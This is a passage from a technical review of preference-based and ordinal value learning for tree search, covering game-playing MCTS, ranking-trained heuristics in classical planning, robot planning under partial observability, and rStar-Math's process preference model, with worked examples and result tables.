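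u(i,j) = w(i,j) / (w(i,j) + w(j,i)) + √(α ln t / (w(i,j) + w(j,i)))

Here t is the number of comparisons made at the node and α controls exploration. A move is a candidate for best move if its estimate is at least 0.5 against every other move. The rule picks one candidate as the first move, favouring the one it picked last time. The second is the move with the highest optimistic estimate against the first.

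Suppose a node has two moves, i and j, i has won six of their eight comparisons, and α is 0.5. The estimate for j is 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61, so j is still a candidate. If i has won 60 of 80, the estimate for j falls to 0.25 + 0.17 = 0.42 and only i remains. The rule can then pick i twice, and if it does, the program follows only that branch and makes no comparison at the node.

Until nodes settle in this way, the number of rollouts per iteration grows exponentially with depth, up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ for a tree n levels deep. A ten-level tree needs up to 512, compared with one in the ordinary search. Each of the two moves at its root is represented by the winner of a knockout among up to 256 rollouts, so the search compares something close to the best outcome of each move instead of the average. This could mislead the search when good outcomes depend on luck.

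Joppen and colleagues compared their preference-based search with a numerical search on the 8-puzzle. They limited both methods by the number of simulated moves, from 100 to 5 million per decision, so the preference-based search's extra rollouts counted toward its limit. With at most about 1,000 simulated moves, both methods failed most of the time and the numerical search did somewhat better. With more moves, and with each method at its best settings, the preference-based search usually did slightly better.

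The difference was larger when the settings were not the best. The preference-based search performed almost as well with settings at the 80th percentile as with the best, while the numerical search lost considerably more and seemed to get stuck in local optima. With poor settings and a large budget, though, the preference-based search improved more slowly. The two searches also differ in how they explore and in what they pass up the tree, so the experiment doesn't show whether comparisons alone explain the robustness.

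Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out a further problem, that a search learning only from direct comparisons needs more rollouts to get a first impression of the moves. For ten moves, it needs 45 rollouts, one for each pair, while an ordinary search needs ten. Their own method avoids both problems by storing the results of earlier rollouts at each node. Every iteration follows one path, runs one rollout, and compares the new result with the stored ones. The method then uses UCT with a move's Borda score in place of its average result. The Borda score is the average chance that a result from this move beats a result from another move at the same node, with ties counting half.

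Joppen and Fürnkranz give an example with two moves. Three rollouts from move *a* scored 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and three from move *b* scored 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. The averages are 0.4 and 0.3, so ordinary search chooses *a*. But *a* beats *b* in only three of the nine pairwise comparisons, so the ordinal search chooses *b*. Which choice is right depends on whether the chance of a large score is worth the risk of a low one.

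This disagreement disappears when a rollout can only succeed or fail. The chance that one move beats another is then ½(1 + p − q), as in Luo and colleagues' pair labels, so the Borda score ranks the moves in the same order as their average results. An ordinal search therefore offers little for mathematics problems with a right or wrong answer, unless the rollouts also receive a finer grade.

Video games provide finer grades, since a player can win with a high or a low score. The researchers tested seven games with budgets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 simulated moves per decision. For each game and budget, they ran each search 40 times at each of 36 settings and reported the best setting. They ranked the methods by win rate and score, with 1 as the best rank. In the table, the ranks are averages over all 28 combinations of game and budget, and the win rates are averages over the seven games.

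| Search | Average rank | Win rate, 250 moves | Win rate, 10,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | 1.9 | 73.9% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary | 3.1 | 73.2% | 91.8% |
| Preference-based | 4.3 | 54.6% | 88.2% |

The preference-based search did badly with small budgets, as its need for many rollouts would suggest, and nearly caught up with a budget of 10,000. The ordinal search ranked significantly better than the other two, largely because it scored higher. It won hardly more games than the ordinary search. In one game that both always won with the largest budget, the ordinal search averaged 72.5 points and the ordinary search 44.4.

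The ordinary search averages results, so it needs a number for each one, and the researchers had to invent a scale that put every win above every loss. They acknowledge that a different scale would change its performance. They also tried rescaling the numbers at each node to fill the range from 0 to 1, but the average rank stayed at 3.1. The ordinal search's gain thus seems to come from ignoring the distances between results, and not just from putting them on a convenient scale. However, a Borda score took 3 to 20 times as long to compute as an average, and the budget doesn't include this extra time.

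### When a ranking is enough for planning

Classical planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, when every action has a known effect. A planner's value estimate is called a heuristic. It usually estimates the cost of the remaining actions, so lower values are better.

Greedy best-first search uses its heuristic only to choose which state to expand next, always taking the state with the lowest value from its queue of unexpanded states. Hao, Trevizan and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding GBFS through Learned Pairwise Rankings*, state as a lemma that two heuristics produce the same search if they put the states in the same order and break ties in the same way. Adding 1,000 to every value or multiplying every value by 100 therefore does not change the search.

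A*, another standard search method, expands the state with the lowest sum g + h, where g is the cost of the path so far and h is the heuristic value. Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, give the exact condition under which each method expands only the states on a cheapest path. Each time the search chooses from the queue, the state s that lies on this path must come strictly before every other state t in the queue:

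- Greedy best-first search: h(s) < h(t)
- A*: g(s) + h(s) < g(t) + h(t)

The condition for A* also concerns an order, but of the sums g + h. It can be rewritten as h(t) − h(s) > g(s) − g(t), so the gap between two heuristic values has to exceed the difference between the costs of reaching the two states. The scale of the heuristic therefore matters.

A problem with four states illustrates both conditions. From the start S, one action leads to A and another to B, each at a cost of 1. One more action reaches the goal G, at a cost of 1 from A or 3 from B. The lowest-cost plan goes through A and has a total cost of 2.

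| Heuristic | A | B | G | Mean squared error | Greedy search expands | A* expands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True remaining cost | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | S, A | S, A |
| Rough estimate | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.81 | S, B | S, B, A |
| Ranking on a small scale | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.65 | S, A | S, A, B |
| The same ranking × 100 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 397 | S, A | S, A |

The rough estimate has the lowest error of the three imperfect heuristics, but it puts B ahead of A, so the greedy search returns a plan that costs 4. Both versions of the ranking lead the greedy search straight to the goal. On the small scale, A* expands B unnecessarily after expanding A, because the sum for B is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 and the sum for G is 2 + 0.1 = 2.1. The condition requires h(B) to exceed h(G) by more than 1, but the gap is 0.2. Multiplying the ranking by 100 widens the gap to 20, which prevents the extra expansion but makes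 the values far too large as estimates of cost.

Even exact remaining costs can mislead a greedy search. Chrestien and colleagues give an example in which one first action costs 8 and leaves a remaining cost of 3, while the alternative costs 2 and leaves 8. Greedy search considers only the remaining cost, so it chooses the plan with a total cost of 11 over the one with a total of 10.

### Training a heuristic from solved problems

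The standard way to train a heuristic is regression. A planner solves many small problems optimally, and a network learns to predict the remaining cost of each state along the solutions. To train a ranking, Chrestien and colleagues take the same solutions and add the states that would have been in the search queue at each step. They form a preference pair from each state on the solution and each of the others in the queue. Their loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with lower values preferred. For A*, they add the path cost g to each score before taking the difference. Since g is in real units of cost, this loss penalises a heuristic on the wrong scale, which an ordinary pairwise loss can't do.

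These pairs let a heuristic learn from states off the solution path without cost labels. Regression can use such a state only if a planner first solves the problem from there, which takes a lot of computation. If training leaves these states out, a heuristic can predict the cost of every state on the path perfectly and still give lower values to states off the path. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) gives an example in which a heuristic with no training error misleads a greedy search, while one trained on the ranking leads the search directly to the goal. Dead ends are also easier to handle, because the heuristic only has to rank them last instead of predicting their true cost, which is infinite.

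However, training on these pairs assumes that the recorded solution is better than its alternatives. When a problem has several solutions of equal cost, a state can be preferred in one and rejected in another. Chrestien and colleagues tested this on a small grid with 70 shortest paths. Even with all 70 in the training set, A* with the learned values expanded only states on a shortest path. A more basic objection is that a ranking doesn't give the user an estimate of a plan's cost. *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* (2023) defends cost estimates on these grounds, with the example of a navigation app that shows the travel time as well as the next turn.

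Chrestien and colleagues compared the losses on eight kinds of problem, including sliding-tile puzzles and Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. For the grid problems, they trained on 20,000 examples of each kind and tested mostly on larger ones. For example, they trained on mazes of 15×15 squares and tested on mazes of up to 60×60. They trained the same networks with each loss. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the 16 test sets.

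| Training loss | States used | Solved with A* | Solved with greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on remaining cost | Solution path | 67.8% | 72.4% |
| Ranking of consecutive states | Solution path | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| Ranking for greedy search | Path and neighbours | 75.5% | 77.9% |
| Ranking for A* | Path and neighbours | 79.6% | 77.6% |

The first two rows are the fairest test of ranking against regression, since both losses used the same states. Ranking raised the average by 6.4 points with A* and by 1.8 with greedy search. A good part of the gain with A* comes from elevator-control problems, of which regression solved 36% and ranking 75%. Without them, the gain is 4.2 points. Adding the neighbouring states brought a further 5.4 points with A* and 3.7 with greedy search, when each search used the ranking loss designed for it. A large share of the total improvement therefore came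 from information that the regression model was not given.

The researchers' claim that their ranking losses were always better than regression is slightly too strong, because on four of the easier test sets greedy search solved the same percentage of problems with regression as with its own ranking loss. The more practical finding is that the loss should match the search algorithm. A* solved 49% of the largest mazes with the heuristic trained for it and 37% with the one trained for greedy search.

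### Fewer pairs and larger problems

The number of pairs in this method grows with the square of the length of the solution. Hao and colleagues reduce this number by using transitivity, which means that if G comes before A and A comes before B, then G comes before B. They require each state on the solution to rank ahead of its parent and its siblings, and the other comparisons follow from these. In the four-state example, three pairs are enough: A before S, A before B, and G before A. For a solution of 20 steps with five possible actions at each, their method needs 100 pairs, while the earlier method needs 840.

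Pairs of parent and child states also help make scores consistent across depths, which a greedy search needs because it compares states from all over the tree. Sibling pairs alone would not determine how scores at one depth compare with scores at another. A program that only chooses the next action, and never returns to an earlier branch, needs less consistency. *Graph Neural Network Based Action Ranking for Planning* (Mangannavar, Lee and colleagues, 2024) therefore ranks actions instead of states, since a ranking of actions needs to be consistent only locally.

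Hao and colleagues train a model that passes both states of a pair through the same network and predicts their order from the difference between the two outputs. After training, they extract a single score for each state, so the search runs the network once per state rather than once per comparison. They tested the method on 900 problems from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, 90 from each of ten domains, with 30 minutes per problem. The training problems were all small, while two-thirds of the test problems were medium or large. They used two existing network designs, GOOSE and STRIPS-HGN, and trained each in three ways.

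| Training | Solved with GOOSE | Solved with STRIPS-HGN |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on remaining cost | 345 | 233 |
| Ranking, all pairs (Chrestien and colleagues) | 389 | 111 |
| Ranking, parent and sibling pairs | 421 | 307 |

With parent and sibling pairs, ranking solved 22% more problems than regression when both used GOOSE and 32% more when both used STRIPS-HGN. Three of the ten domains accounted for 59 of the 76 additional problems solved with GOOSE, and four domains showed no change. On medium and large problems the total rose from 93 to 155, so ranking generalised better to problems larger than those used in training. As in the earlier study, the regression models were trained only on states on the solution path. Hao and colleagues did not train a ranking on those states alone, so their figures combine the effect of comparing states with the effect of extra data.

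A ranking loss can also do much worse than regression, as it did for STRIPS-HGN trained on all pairs. The network is slow to train, and training on this larger set of pairs failed to converge in two domains. Hao and colleagues also used an older version of the network than Chrestien and colleagues did, which may explain part of the difference.

None of the trained models solved more problems than FF, a heuristic designed by hand in 2001. FF solved 430 of the 900 problems, nine more than the best ranking model. The ranking model generally expanded fewer states and found lower-cost plans, but running a neural network on every state took so long that it lost the advantage. *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance* (2025) combines both kinds of guidance. Its search keeps one queue ordered by a learned ranking and another ordered by a standard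 heuristic, and takes states from each in turn, so a mistake in the ranking can delay the search but can't fully determine which states it expands.

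## Robot planning: learning from pairs of search histories

The planners in the previous section always know the exact state, but a robot often does not. Suppose a robot has to fetch a hammer from a narrow cabinet and a box stands in the way. The camera shows neither the hammer's exact position nor its shape, and a blind grab could knock the box over. In a good plan, the robot moves the box first to clear the way and get a better view. *Preference learning for guiding the tree search in continuous POMDPs* (Ahn, Son and colleagues, 2023) presents a tree search for such problems called Preference-Guided POMCPOW. Its value model learns from pairs of histories produced by earlier searches.

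### Search when the state is hidden

The usual model for these problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the robot acts, the state changes, and the robot receives an observation that gives only indirect evidence of the new state. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and the belief is the probability distribution over states given that history. Each node in the search tree represents a history instead of a known state.

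POMCPOW, the underlying search, comes from Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search to actions and observations that vary continuously, such as gripper positions and camera images. An ordinary search fails here because it never samples exactly the same action or observation twice. Every simulation starts a new branch, and the tree never grows beyond its first layer. POMCPOW therefore uses progressive widening, which lets a node gain a new child only while it has at most

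k · N^α

children, where N is the number of visits to the node and the designer chooses k and α. Otherwise the simulation continues through an existing child. With both constants at 0.5, as in one of Ahn and colleagues' tasks, a node with 100 visits has about five children.

The search represents each belief by particles, which are complete guesses at the hidden state. When observations were continuous, earlier methods left a single particle at each new node, so they planned as if the robot would know the hidden state after one step. Such a search assigns no value to moving a box just to look behind it. POMCPOW collects several particles at a node and weights each by how likely the observation would be if that guess were correct.

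When a simulation reaches a new history, POMCPOW estimates that history's value with a rollout, usually of random actions. Ahn and colleagues consider this estimate very crude and found the search too slow for robots that work with camera images and several objects. Their system uses a value model instead of the rollout, and it chooses new actions with a trained policy instead of at random.

### Why the failures make regression difficult

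The training data are the search trees from earlier planning problems. Each simulated history has a particle attached, so the program can check with certainty whether that history reached the goal. Failed histories outnumbered successful ones by about ten to one in these experiments.

Regression would train the value model to predict the total future reward of each history. Ahn and colleagues argue that this would take far too much data, because the number of possible histories is infinite and each one contains high-dimensional observations. They also found regression more sensitive to noise when data were scarce.

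The rewards in their simplest task show how the imbalance contributes. The robot gains 100 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move, with a limit of 30 moves. A history that succeeds after ten moves is worth 90, and one that never succeeds −30. With ten such failures for every success, a network that can't yet distinguish them minimises its squared error by predicting about −19 for all of them. That prediction is off by 11 for each failure and by 109 for the success, so the success accounts for ten-elevenths of the total squared error. The few successes in the data therefore heavily influence what the network learns next. Path length has little influence at this stage, since an extra move changes the reward by only 1.

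Comparisons reuse the rare successes. One success and ten failures make ten preference pairs, each containing the success. The pairs add no new experience, but each trains the model directly on the distinction the search needs. Ren and colleagues faced a similar imbalance with their robot arm and discarded many low-value examples, which biased their value estimates. When each pair has one success and one failure, discarding failures at random does not cause this bias, because it multiplies every history's odds of success by the same factor, which cancels out of the difference between two scores.

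### Labelling and balancing the pairs

Ahn and colleagues make each preference pair as follows:

1. They sample two histories from the same search tree, at least one of which reached the goal.
2. They cut each history off at some time step, so that the model learns to judge unfinished plans.
3. If only one of the two belongs to a successful history, they prefer that one.
4. If both do, they prefer the one with fewer steps left to the goal. An equal number of steps counts as a tie.

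Researchers in theorem proving also order the states on a successful path by their distance to the end. In the cabinet example, suppose the robot has moved the box aside in one history and reaches the goal two steps later, while in another it has put the box down in an awkward place and needs four more steps. The rule ranks the first history above the second, and both above a history in which the robot never retrieves the hammer. It treats all actions as having the same cost, but it could compare total remaining costs instead.

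Each of these labels comes from a single outcome, so they are noisy. A sensible opening can be labeled a failure because a random action later in the simulation dropped the object.

A tree with 10 successes and 100 failures has 1,000 success-failure pairs but only 45 pairs of successes. When the researchers trained on every pair, the model became worse at ordering the successes, so they used equal numbers of each kind. Half the training pairs therefore concern path length, which has little effect on the regression loss. The paper describes no comparable balancing for the regression model.

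The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with an allowance for ties. If P is the model's predicted chance that history i is better than history j, the loss for the pair is

−y · ln P − (1 − y) · ln(1 − P)

where y is 1 if i is better, 0 if j is better and 0.5 for a tie. A tie pulls the two scores together. Both histories come from the same tree, so nothing makes scores comparable between problems, but a search never needs to compare them. Within a tree the pairs can span different branches and depths, unlike the sibling pairs in the Othello study.

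### The learned value and policy in the search

When the search adds a new history to the tree, it computes

r + γ · V

where r is the real reward for the latest step, V is the learned score of the new history, and γ is a discount on later rewards, which was 1 in these tasks. Backup then treats this sum like the result of a rollout. The reward is in fixed units and the learned score is not, which is one reason the search needs retuning.

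The policy learns from the same preference pairs. A second output of the value network scores a history together with a proposed action, before the resulting observation is known. Ideally, the policy would propose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of this score, but drawing such samples exactly takes too long. Ahn and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder, a network that generates new samples resembling its training data. They train it on random actions and give those with higher scores more weight. They preferred this to imitating the successful histories because each tree contains few of them and because a policy trained by imitation may keep proposing nearly the same action.

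### Results in three tasks

The experiments compared three main systems, all based on POMCPOW.

| System | Source of new actions | Value of a new history |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Random sampling | Random rollout |
| Regression-guided | Policy imitating successful histories | Model trained on future reward with squared error |
| Preference-guided | Policy trained on preference scores | Model trained on preference pairs |

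A fourth system was preference-guided but left out the pairs of two successes.

In the light-dark room, a robot moves across a flat surface towards a small circular goal. It can observe its position almost exactly along one line, but the error grows with distance from that line, so a detour towards it can be worthwhile. With training data from only 10 search trees, both preference-guided versions succeeded in 80% of attempts using 100 simulations. The regression-guided system needed 200 to reach the same rate, as did the unguided search. With 100 trees, the regression-guided system improved and the gap narrowed, but the preference-guided versions still succeeded more often. They also found short paths with fewer simulations, although the unguided search eventually found paths of similar length.

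The second task was a simulated version of the cabinet problem. The robot knows what kinds of object are present, but a box completely hides the target. It has six steps to pick up and place objects and bring the target to a stand beside it. The learned policy chose only where to place things. The preference-guided systems again had the highest success rates, with 10 trees and with 100. Additional tests with 50 and 300 trees gave the same ranking. With 300 trees, the full preference-guided system found nearly optimal plans. The regression-guided system's plans were close in length, but it succeeded less often.

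Training on pairs of two successes made no clear difference to the success rate in the light-dark room, where the robot has plenty of moves to correct a mistake. In the cabinet task with 10 trees, the version trained on these pairs did better than the one without them. Ahn and colleagues attribute the improvement to the task's six-step limit, which makes slow plans fail.

In the third task, a real robot had to identify the objects and estimate their positions from camera images. Using 50 simulations and training data from 100 trees, the preference-guided system succeeded more often than the unguided search with all three targets: a hammer, a drill and a driver. It outperformed the regression-guided system only with the hammer and had the same success rate with the other two. Perception probably limited the benefit of better guidance, since the search often had no particle that matched the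 real scene.

The planning times for 50 simulations, in seconds, were as follows:

| System | Hammer | Drill | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 142 | 137 | 150 |
| Regression-guided | 75 | 75 | 71 |
| Preference-guided, without success pairs | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| Preference-guided | 55 | 64 | 62 |

Either kind of training roughly halved the time. The full preference-guided system was on average 17% faster than the regression-guided one, while the version without success pairs was only about 3% faster. All these times are too long for a robot that must react immediately.

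Each comparison also depends on the exploration constant C in the selection rule. Ahn and colleagues set it separately because the methods' values have different scales. The preference-guided systems used 20 in the light-dark room, 0.5 in the simulated cabinet and 20 in the task with unknown objects. The other two systems used 50, 100 and 200 in the same tasks. Ahn and colleagues don't explain how they chose these constants or how much the results change with other settings. A poorly chosen constant could explain part of the difference between two systems, especially when they have few simulations.

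### What caused the difference

The regression-guided system differed from the preference-based one in both its value model and its policy, so its lower success rate can't be attributed to the value loss alone. Its imitation policy learned only from successful histories, about one in eleven of those available, while the preference-based policy also learned from failures. With 10 search trees, the difference in policies could explain much of the gap even if the two value models were equally good. A clean test would give both systems the same policy and change only the value loss.

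The paper examines the value models on their own only once. Ahn and colleagues trained the models on 50 trees, then mapped the scores that each gave to different places for putting down the box. The preference-trained model clearly separated places that would leave the target visible from places that would hide it, and the regression model did not. This supports their explanation, but it is a single illustrated scene with no measure of accuracy.

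The earlier system that they extended provides a better-controlled comparison. *Representation, learning, and planning algorithms for geometric task and motion planning* (Kim, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2021) studies robots that move objects past obstacles when every position is known. Its planner combines a hand-designed estimate of how many objects still have to move with a learned score for each possible action, such as moving a particular box to the kitchen. The researchers trained the score on 250 solved problems in two ways. One was regression on the number of steps left. The other was a ranking loss that required the action in the recorded plan to score at least 1 higher than every alternative, much like the margin in the Othello study.

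The planner, the network's input and the training problems were the same for both losses. With a limit of 100 explored nodes, the planner solved 91% of problems with the ranking loss and 55% with regression. The median number of nodes was 31 with ranking and 58 with regression. After training on tasks with one box to deliver, the ranking function raised success on harder tasks with four boxes to 96%, from 56% with the hand-designed estimate alone.

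But the two losses did not use the same information. The recorded plans give a number of remaining steps only for the actions that the robot took. Regression uses only those actions, while the ranking loss also uses the untried ones and treats them all as worse. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose this assumption, which they call pessimism. It is often reasonable, though an untried action may be just as good. As in classical planning, the result combines the effect of comparing actions with the effect of extra training examples.

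### Later robotics work

A later paper, *RoboMonkey* (2025), better isolates the effect of the loss. It describes a robot controller that samples many candidate actions and uses a trained verifier to choose among them. The researchers trained one verifier with the Bradley-Terry loss and another to predict each candidate's distance from the correct action. The two performed similarly in familiar environments. In unfamiliar ones, with 64 candidates, the actions chosen by the Bradley-Terry verifier had a 6% lower error. This is good evidence that training on comparisons can help a model generalise, although the gain is much smaller than the differences between Ahn and colleagues' complete systems. The setting is also simpler than tree search, because the verifier judges only the next action, whereas a tree search has to compare histories of different lengths.

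*Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) follows the same approach. For each recorded state, it generates eight candidate action sequences and compares them in pairs. The preferred sequence in each pair is the one closer to what the robot did in a successful attempt. This gives up to 28 comparisons per state without running any candidate to the end of the task.

The form of the comparison can matter too. *Robometer* (2026) trained a model to judge videos of robots at work, partly from preferences between two videos. It compared the Bradley-Terry loss, which uses a separate score for each video, with a version in which the network sees both videos together and predicts which is better. On unfamiliar data, the joint version raised a measure of agreement with the correct ranking from 0.325 to 0.655. A tree search could use the joint prediction as a training aid, but it would still need a separate score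 for each node.

*Motus2* (2026) reports such scores over the course of a task. Its value model scores robot attempts relative to one another on a scale from −1 to 1, and the scores are not probabilities of success. In one failed attempt to put a phone in a box, the score rose to 0.60 once the phone was inside and fell to −0.26 only after the robot had repeatedly failed to close the lid. Successful attempts at several tasks ended at about 0.63 to 0.65. A search that stopped when the score peaked would have rated the failed attempt almost as highly as a successful one.

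Other methods guide robot planning without comparisons. *REAP* (2026) learns Q-values by reinforcement learning, using a motion planner's checks of whether each movement is possible. During the search, it calls the motion planner about a tenth as often as classical and other learned methods do. *Prime the search* (Lee, Joo and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with Preference-Guided POMCPOW, avoids training a value model because collecting planning experience takes a lot of resources. It asks a language model for five plans, tries to carry them out in simulation, and uses the failed attempts as the first branches of a Monte Carlo search that still scores new nodes with rollouts. On six problems with fully visible objects, it solved between 84% and 100% of trials, while the same kind of search without the language model solved between 0% and 80%.

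## rStar-Math: comparing the best and worst next steps

A tree search over mathematical reasoning also has to evaluate partial solutions from very few attempts. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the results of those attempts only to pick out the best and worst next steps, and trains a value model, called a process preference model, to score the best above the worst. A small language model proposes the steps, and the 7-billion-parameter preference model scores them. Microsoft Research Asia released the system in January 2025. The group's previous paper, *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (2024), also used Monte Carlo tree search with small models, but had a second language model check the solutions it found.

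### Steps that have to run as code

Each step in rStar-Math is a short piece of Python with the reasoning written as a comment. In the algebra problem, a step might have the comment "cross-multiply" and define the equation 5x = 2(3x − 7) for a Python algebra library to solve. The program runs the new code together with the code from all earlier steps, and discards the new step if the code fails.

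This check removes steps whose code fails to run, but code can run without errors and still give a wrong answer. In one example from the paper, the task is to find the fourth corner, with an x-coordinate greater than 7, of a parallelogram whose other corners are (5, 3), (6, 8) and (7, 4). The code for the policy's first formula runs but gives (6, −1). Only a later step tests the condition and replaces the formula with one that gives the right corner, (8, 9).

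### How the Q-values accumulate

To generate training data, the search normally ran 16 rollouts on each problem, with eight candidates per step and at most 16 steps. Every rollout starts from the problem and continues to a final answer, which counts as +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The program adds this result to a running total q for every step on the path. A step's Q-value is its average result,

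Q = q / N

where N is the number of visits to the step. Three successes and one failure give q = 2 and Q = 0.5. If p is the share of successes, Q equals 2p − 1, so it contains the same information as a soft label on a scale from −1 to 1. The selection rule is UCT with a constant of 2. The larger constant exactly offsets the wider scale, so the search makes the same choices as it would with success rates and C = 1.

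Each step gets few rollouts, although Guan and colleagues describe the rollouts as extensive. Sixteen rollouts spread over eight first steps give each an average of two visits, and most later steps get fewer, so many Q-values come from a single outcome. The researchers agree that the values are too imprecise to serve as training targets. They argue that even human experts struggle to rank several correct steps by quality, but that Q-values can reliably separate good steps from bad ones. The binomial figures for eight rollouts support this second claim when the true success rates are far apart, but one or two rollouts are much less reliable.

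### From sibling steps to four pairs

At each step, rStar-Math compares candidates that follow the same earlier steps. It takes the two with the highest Q-values as positives and the two with the lowest as negatives. The positives must lead to a correct final answer and the negatives to a wrong one. Pairing each positive with each negative gives four preference pairs.

Suppose the algebra solution has reached x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. Six candidate steps pass the code check, and 16 rollouts go through them:

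| Candidate step | Successes | Failures | q | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cross-multiply to get 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| B. Try whole numbers one after another | 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.33 |
| C. Give the equation to the algebra library | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| D. Invert both sides to get (3x − 7)/x = 5/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E. Cross-multiply wrongly to get 2x = 5(3x − 7) | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| F. Set x = 2, because the numerators must match | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

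The positives are A and C, and the negatives are E and F. Each positive is preferred to each negative, which gives four pairs. No pair includes B or D, and none compares A with C. One rollout from C failed, and the paper doesn't specify whether a single success is enough for a step to count as leading to a correct answer.

Leaving out B and D avoids a comparison that would be close to a guess, since B's Q-value comes from three rollouts and D's from two. But the highest and lowest Q-values can also be due to luck. Step F is wrong, but a correct step whose only rollout failed would have the same Q-value. When each step in a pair has had only one visit, the label depends on just two rollouts, so it is noisy.

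The final step needs a different rule because solutions that are identical up to that point rarely end in different answers. The program drops the requirement of a shared beginning and takes the two correct solutions with the highest average Q-values and the two wrong ones with the lowest, from anywhere in the problem's tree. These pairs teach the model to compare complete solutions, as it must at test time. *MASPRM* (2025), which trains a value model for teams of language-model agents, uses a similar rule, taking up to four steps from each end of the ranking and forming at most eight pairs per tree.

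### The loss and the range of scores

The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over the four pairs:

−¼ · Σ ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the problem, y⁺ and y⁻ are the partial solutions ending in the preferred and rejected steps, and r is the model's score. If the model scores A at 0.8, C at 0.5, E at −0.4 and F at −0.6, the four differences are 1.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.1, and the loss is about 0.28.

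Guan and colleagues built the preference model from the fine-tuned policy by replacing the next-token prediction layer with one that outputs a single number, which a tanh function keeps between −1 and 1. Two scores can therefore differ by at most 2, and the loss on a pair can't fall below about 0.13. This limits how far the Bradley-Terry loss can widen the gap, but it also prevents the model from representing a step whose odds of success are more than e² (about 7.4) times those of its sibling.

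The scores have the same range as the results of rollouts, but they are not estimates of success. In one solution in the paper, the first five steps score −0.46, 0.54, 0.9989, 0.9999 and 1.0. The first step only loads the algebra library and defines two variables, which can hardly have made a wrong answer more likely. For steps before the final one, the training pairs compare only siblings, so scores at different depths need not be comparable.

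### Four rounds of self-training

The researchers collected 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers, some of them written by GPT-4. In each round, they used the search to generate solutions, then trained a new policy and a new preference model on those solutions for the next round. For each problem, they trained the policy on the two correct solutions with the highest average Q-values. They started the policy's training from the original base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in every round. They trained the preference model only on problems with both correct and wrong solutions.

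The first round needed a 236-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, to propose the steps. It took about two weeks on 80 H100 processors, even though it ran only eight rollouts per problem, with five candidates per step. Later rounds used the team's own 7-billion-parameter policies on 60 smaller A100 processors. Each took three days, except the last, which took a week.

| Round | Models in the search | Training problems solved | Olympiad-level problems solved | New policy alone on MATH | First policy with new preference model on MATH |
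|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 236B model | 60.2% | 21.0% | 69.6% | 75.2% |
| 2 | Policy 1 | 66.6% | 56.0% | 73.6% | 84.1% |
| 3 | Policy 2, preference model 2 | 77.9% | 62.2% | 75.8% | 85.2% |
| 4 | Policy 3, preference model 3 | 90.3% | 80.6% | 78.4% | 87.0% |

From round three, q for a new step starts at the preference model's score instead of 0. Before then, a step's Q-value carried no information until a rollout had passed through it. If the score is 0.6, three successes and one failure bring q to 2.6 and Q to 0.65, compared with 0.5 without the model. After 40 visits with the same success rate, Q would be 0.515, so the starting score matters most for steps with few visits.

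Each new preference model therefore learns partly from the previous model's scores. Suppose two siblings have each had one failed rollout, and the old model scored one 0.9 and the other −0.9. Their Q-values are −0.1 and −1.9, so the old model's scores alone determine which counts as worse. The program still checks every completed solution against the known answer. This limits the effect of wrong scores, because a step that never led to a correct answer can't become a positive example.

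The last column of the table best measures the preference models because the policy stays the same. The largest gain, from 75.2% to 84.1%, came in round two, before any preference model had scored a node. Round two had twice as many rollouts per problem, and its steps came from the same policy that the test uses. The next two rounds added 1.1 and 1.8 points on MATH. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a competition for strong American high-school students, they raised accuracy from 26.7% to 43.3%, or by five problems.

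Scoring nodes probably helped more with finding solutions to train on. The search solved 67.4% of the MATH-level training problems in each of the first two rounds and 88.7% in the third, although the policy had also improved by then. The fourth round's figures are partly due to extra search, because the researchers ran 64 and then up to 128 more rollouts on problems that were still unsolved. They stopped after checking 20 of the remaining problems by hand and finding that 19 had incorrect reference answers.

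### The preference model against two alternatives

The team compared the final preference model with an outcome reward model, trained with the same pairwise loss on complete solutions, and a process model, trained to predict the Q-value of every step by minimising mean squared error. All three had the same architecture and training settings, and all learned from solutions generated in round four. The team also matched the Q-value model's training problems to the preference model's.

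Every system used the same policy. The outcome model selected solutions by best-of-n, while the two process models guided a tree search. The second column shows how many complete solutions each system chose its answer from.

| Test | Solutions per problem | Outcome model, best-of-n | Q-value regression, tree search | Preference model, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8 | 82.6% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
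| AIME 2024 | 16 | 26.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 16 | 65.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 8 | 55.1% | 62.9% | 65.3% |
| College Math | 8 | 55.5% | 57.6% | 59.0% |
| GSM8K | 8 | 92.3% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Gaokao 2023 | 8 | 72.5% | 79.5% | 80.5% |

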